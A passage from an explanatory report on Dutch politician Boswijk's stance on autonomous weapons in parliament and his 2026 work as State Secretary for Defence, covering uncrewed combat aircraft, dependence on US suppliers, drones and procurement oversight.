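Van Dijk asked for a follow-up debate, held on 22 December 2022, and was the only member to speak, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Autonome wapens*. He and Alexander Hammelburg of D66 proposed that the Netherlands work with like-minded states for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. They pointed out in *Motie van de leden Jasper van Dijk en Hammelburg* (2022) that a single country could block such a treaty under the consensus rule of the CCW. The house rejected the motion the same day, with the CDA against and its coalition partner D66 in favour, according to the Tweede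 Kamer's *Stemming motie Autonome wapens* (2022). The house usually counts votes by party, so this shows the CDA's position and not how Boswijk himself voted, but it matches what he had said in October.

No later speech by Boswijk on autonomous weapons is known from his time in parliament. He also did not sign the main motion on military AI of those years, which Olger van Dijk of the centrist party NSC introduced in December 2024. The Netherlands and South Korea had organised international conferences on responsible military AI in 2023 and 2024. In *Motie van het lid Olger van Dijk c.s*, Van Dijk, Van der Wal and colleagues (2024) asked the government to keep a leading role in those talks and, if possible, to reach international standards. The six signatories came from both coalition and opposition parties. The lack of Boswijk's signature does not show that he disagreed, since members often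 support motions they have not signed.

In 2025 Boswijk signed two motions on defence against drones. In September, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, Boswijk and colleagues (2025), in *Motie van het lid Yeşilgöz-Zegerius c.s*, asked the government to identify and try to change rules that slowed the development and use of anti-drone equipment, and wanted the EU and NATO to give such equipment higher priority. A month later, after suspicious drones had appeared in several places in Europe, Piri, Van Campen and colleagues (2025), in *Motie van het lid Piri c.s*, proposed one or more permanent units with the power to disable drones near critical infrastructure. They considered the existing division of powers too complicated for a quick response. Neither motion mentions AI or how much an anti-drone system may decide by itself, although in 2022 Boswijk had used drone swarms as his example of an attack that people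 could not stop without autonomous weapons.

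## What has he done with military technology as State Secretary for Defence?

When the cabinet changed on 23 February 2026, Boswijk became responsible for much of the equipment he used to question ministers about. The *Nota voor Besluit Taakomschrijving Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026), from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, gives the date of the change.

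Boswijk answers to parliament for equipment, IT and personnel. His predecessor, Gijs Tuinman, was in charge of national resilience and cooperation with the defence industry, as the Staatscourant recorded in 2025. In practice, Boswijk's work overlaps with that of the minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz. She signed the 2 June 2026 letter about a new authority for defence innovation, and he defended the plan in committee the next day.

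Van Lanschot took over as the CDA's defence spokesperson. He spoke for the party in the equipment debate of 3 June, which ran out of time and resumed a week later. In the first session, Jagtenberg, an aerospace engineer and D66 member of parliament, asked Boswijk what had happened to a motion he had introduced when he was a member of parliament himself.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are highly autonomous uncrewed combat aircraft that fly with crewed fighters. The American programme pairs them with the F-35, which the Dutch air force also flies. The Netherlands decided to seek a place in the programme before Boswijk took office, and Tuinman explained that decision to parliament in December 2025.

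Boswijk carried it out. On 19 March he announced that he would sign a letter of acceptance (Ministerie van Defensie, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie*, 2026). He said he was making an exception by telling parliament in advance because he especially valued transparency in this case. Members asked whether he had written only after questions from Argos, an investigative journalism programme. Boswijk (2026) replied that he had written because he planned to sign on 8 April and valued transparency. He answered the defence committee's questions on 7 April, which left members one day to react (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026).

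Boswijk argued that by joining, the Netherlands would learn things it could not learn elsewhere. He told the committee on 10 June that it would be "stupid" to pass up the chance, according to the Tweede Kamer's record. TNO and the aerospace centre NLR take part and get access to test and simulation data. Australia is also in the programme.

Stephan van Baarle of DENK, a left-wing party that campaigns against discrimination, had asked the most detailed questions a week earlier. He put the cost at €50 million to €100 million. According to the Tweede Kamer's record of 3 June, he asked whether the shared data came from combat, who might be fighting, and what would prevent the data from being used to violate international law. He also asked what kind of autonomy the programme was studying, and whether it included systems that select and attack targets without human intervention.

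Boswijk answered part of this on 10 June. He said the Netherlands exchanged data on its own terms and applied its own standards. He mentioned an agreement on the responsible use of AI, which he thought former minister Ruben Brekelmans had initiated. In the debate he did not say whether the research covered aircraft that choose their own targets. The committee had received some written answers the day before. Van Baarle was absent, and nobody else raised the point.

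A "high degree of autonomy" could mean that the aircraft flies itself while the F-35 pilot decides whether it fires, or that the aircraft makes that decision too. Boswijk discussed human control at length in 2021 and 2022 but did not return to it in either June debate.

### Would the Netherlands have to buy it?

Members spent more time discussing dependence on the United States. Laurens Dassen of the pro-European party Volt feared that, as with the F-35, the armed forces would find the American system harder to give up as they learned to use it and connected it to their other equipment. The aircraft would also bring in software from Palantir, the American data-analysis company whose products the government was trying to stop using. Dassen pointed out that no other European country had joined.

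Boswijk replied that this was a research phase with no obligation to buy and no lock-in. That answers the legal question, but Dassen was describing a risk that exists even without an obligation to buy. It depends on whether an alternative is available when the research ends.

A French-German project for a new fighter had collapsed days before the second session. Jagtenberg supported Dutch participation in CCA but wanted the Netherlands to develop its own uncrewed fighter as well. She argued that it did not have to copy the large American type, because experts recommended a mix of systems. She also argued that Dutch companies could build something effective and affordable.

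Boswijk thought this unrealistic. He said the branches of the armed forces had given him a wish list of €80 billion, but he had €19 billion, which also had to pay for barracks, uniforms and vehicles. He preferred to bring a few European countries together, and left that evening for talks in Germany, with more planned in Paris the next week. He admitted that he saw too few promising European projects for aircraft. Dassen therefore had a point, at least about combat aircraft, that the policy lacked a European half.

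According to written answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the ministry was also exploring programmes for uncrewed systems inside and outside Europe in a project called MOBIUS, and it expected knowledge from CCA to help. On 2 July, Jagtenberg (2026) argued in *Motie van het lid Jagtenberg c.s* that Dutch industry already had much of the technology needed for such a system. She wrote that new initiatives should complement existing ones, so she was not asking Boswijk to leave the American programme.

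### Old shoes and new ones

Boswijk's general approach to foreign suppliers, which he calls a two-track policy, is to keep using what works while building a European alternative. He told the committee that you cannot throw away your old shoes before you have new ones. He applied this approach to Palantir. He considered Dutch dependence on the company limited and wanted the government to be free of it within two years at most. Dassen thought two years was too long and asked why parliament had not heard about the plan a month earlier.

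The policy is most convincing for air defence. Many countries are waiting for the American Patriot system, and early in 2026 the Netherlands was offered a place near the front of the queue. Boswijk accepted because he saw no equivalent, and he said Ukrainians still called the Patriot the best air defence. Jagtenberg objected that it would arrive too late to solve the immediate shortage. Boswijk agreed that the wait was a problem but did not think it was a reason to refuse. For the second track, he had just signed an agreement with research institutes and companies, from the electronics group Thales to small firms, to develop and produce air and missile defence together in the Netherlands.

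It was harder to tell whether dependence was falling overall. The coalition aims to buy 50% of defence equipment from Dutch or other European companies and 40% jointly with European partners. Kati Piri of GroenLinks-PvdA asked for the starting point, but nobody could give it. The latest public figure she had found was for 2023, when joint purchases made up 22%. Boswijk thought the ministry had plenty of data but that the result depended on definitions, such as whether to count American weapons built in Europe under licence. He said that reaching the 50% mainly by counting such weapons would be creative bookkeeping, but he would not name a maximum share for them. He promised a breakdown by country of origin in the autumn progress report.

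The ministry told parliament in June 2025 that it had spent about €6.5 billion with American suppliers over five years, and it reported another €730 million in April 2026. Dassen said that more than 95% of major equipment came from the United States. Boswijk objected that the percentage covered only spending abroad and left out many naval projects.

Purchases from Israel divided the committee. Piri and Van Baarle wanted to stop buying from Israeli state companies because of human rights violations. Annabel Nanninga of the right-wing JA21 wanted Boswijk to keep public opinion about Israel out of equipment decisions. Boswijk said he was reducing dependence on Israel where he could, but that no alternative yet protected certain helicopters and armoured vehicles equally well. He considered the safety of Dutch soldiers an ethical matter too. Piri accepted the example of the armoured vehicle but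 pointed to other recent contracts and asked whether Israel had been the only option for all of them. Boswijk answered that it had been for some.

### Drones and the lessons of Ukraine

Boswijk's most frequent lesson from Ukraine is that the country that adapts fastest wins, even against an opponent with better equipment. He said he was looking for a new way of working with companies and researchers more than a new type of drone.

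He was also wary of planning the armed forces around drones. They cause 90% of casualties in Ukraine, he said, and have created zones tens of kilometres deep where hardly anyone can move. But he cited a Ukrainian soldier who had warned against treating this as permanent. New defences might clear the drones from the sky, and armoured vehicles could then manoeuvre again, perhaps in smaller groups. Boswijk concluded that the Netherlands should spread its risks and keep artillery and Patriots.

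Jagtenberg drew a different lesson from the war in Ukraine. She said Ukraine had turned to drones because it was short of artillery, so a country that plans around its existing weapons may overlook a cheaper way to get the same effect. She suggested an independent analysis of which effects the Netherlands could achieve with other systems. Boswijk agreed that the ministry should talk about effects rather than products, but expected to keep many traditional weapons. He described a Leopard tank with autonomous systems around it, possibly controlled from the tank, and frigates working with uncrewed vessels.

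His most concrete step was an agreement with TNO. The institute's chief executive showed him ten promising inventions when they first met on 24 April, and about a month later Boswijk signed the agreement and found the money for it. One of the inventions is a small ammunition factory in a shipping container that can make munitions for drones close to where troops need them. Another is a sensor that allows a drone to steer itself, which matters in Ukraine because jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Boswijk said that few countries had this knowledge and that the Netherlands had it because of its close cooperation with Ukraine. He did not say whether such a drone could also choose its target.

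In April President Zelensky announced that Ukraine had taken a position using only uncrewed systems. Boswijk recognised vehicles he had seen in the Netherlands as a member of parliament in 2022. For him, this was a personal example of what usually goes wrong: Dutch engineers had the vehicles years earlier, but the country never produced them in large numbers.

The new innovation authority is meant to solve this. It will get 10% of the equipment budget and operate at some distance from the ministry. Part of the money will go to research that may produce results in ten or fifteen years, and part to inventions that work but are not yet mass-produced. Boswijk wants the ministry to be the first customer for these inventions and then persuade allies to buy them too. Mona Keijzer, an independent member, said that after four months there were still no decisions or amounts. She also warned that the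 10% would come out of the same budget as ammunition and supplies. When she asked what the ministry would buy first, Boswijk said air defence was the priority but did not name a product.

In June, his main concern about AI was duplicating other countries' work. He said the dumbest thing the Netherlands could do was to set up its authority, throw itself into AI and think it was the only country doing so. He proposed exchanging staff with Germany's equivalent body. He gave high-energy lasers as an example of a sensible division of work, because Germany had stopped its own project after concluding that the Netherlands was five years ahead.

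### Buying faster

Faster procurement reduces oversight, and the Court of Audit had just criticised the ministry for this. According to Nanninga's summary of its report, the court found €4.3 billion in errors and uncertainties in the equipment fund's commitments. For €3.6 billion of this, the ministry had not properly explained why it used exceptions to the normal tender rules. It also had no explicit policy against fraud and corruption.

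Boswijk at first defended the ministry. He said on 3 June that more than one official looked at every purchase, that government auditors checked the prices and that the ministry believed it had explained its choices well enough. A week later he called corruption a greater threat than any external enemy, because it would destroy public support for defence spending.

Nanninga questioned Boswijk about a middleman who, the investigative outlet Follow the Money had reported, won large contracts for supplies to Ukraine while under criminal investigation. Boswijk first said that the ministry no longer worked with the company concerned, then that it still had a contract with another company owned by the same man. He also denied that there had been a press release about the deliveries, but corrected himself on 10 June, saying that there had been one without names or exact numbers. He maintained that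 he could not end the contract without a final conviction. Nanninga cited a procurement expert who considered serious professional misconduct sufficient grounds. Boswijk promised a written answer on whether the ministry could have stopped when the first company lost its licence.

He was more persuasive about why the ministry is slow. Van Lanschot wanted its lawyers to be more enterprising, and complained that possible state aid problems had held up a project for over six months. Boswijk said lawyers will always find a risk if asked, and politicians have to decide whether to accept it. He also blamed parliament, where one of his first debates as a member had been about army trucks that were two centimetres too high. He thought spending whole afternoons on such things had taught officials to avoid mistakes above all else. He said some investments would fail and that he would take responsibility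 for them.

### August to November 2026

In August Boswijk again drew on Ukraine's experience with innovation. He also called for a debate on offensive action in the hybrid conflict with Russia, which involves hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage and cyberattacks. This went further than his position in June. When Peter de Groot of the VVD asked him that month about sabotage of infrastructure, he spoke only of protection and said the armed forces could not cover every threat at home.

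In September the television programme *Nieuwsuur* published an analysis of 77 speeches by members of the government, and judged some of Boswijk's to be almost wholly written by AI. AI-detection software uses patterns in the wording to estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote a text. It can wrongly flag human writing, especially if it is formulaic, as ministerial speeches often are. It also can't identify who used the AI, and officials prepare much of what appears under a State Secretary's name. The Ministerie van Defensie's *Feitelijke vragen van de vaste commissie voor Defensie over de Nederlandse deelname* (2026) shows that in April officials sent Boswijk an internal note asking him to approve the attached answers on CCA. The finding about his speeches is also little guide to his committee debates, where he departs from his notes so often that he promised in June to stick to them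 more.

In October he announced a plan to study a step-by-step return of compulsory service. As a member of parliament he had argued for selective conscription, and he could now have the ministry work out how to do it. The study would have to address the shortage of training places that other members had pointed out to him in 2024.

The November cabinet crisis was unrelated to his portfolio, and he was still State Secretary for Defence on 26 November.
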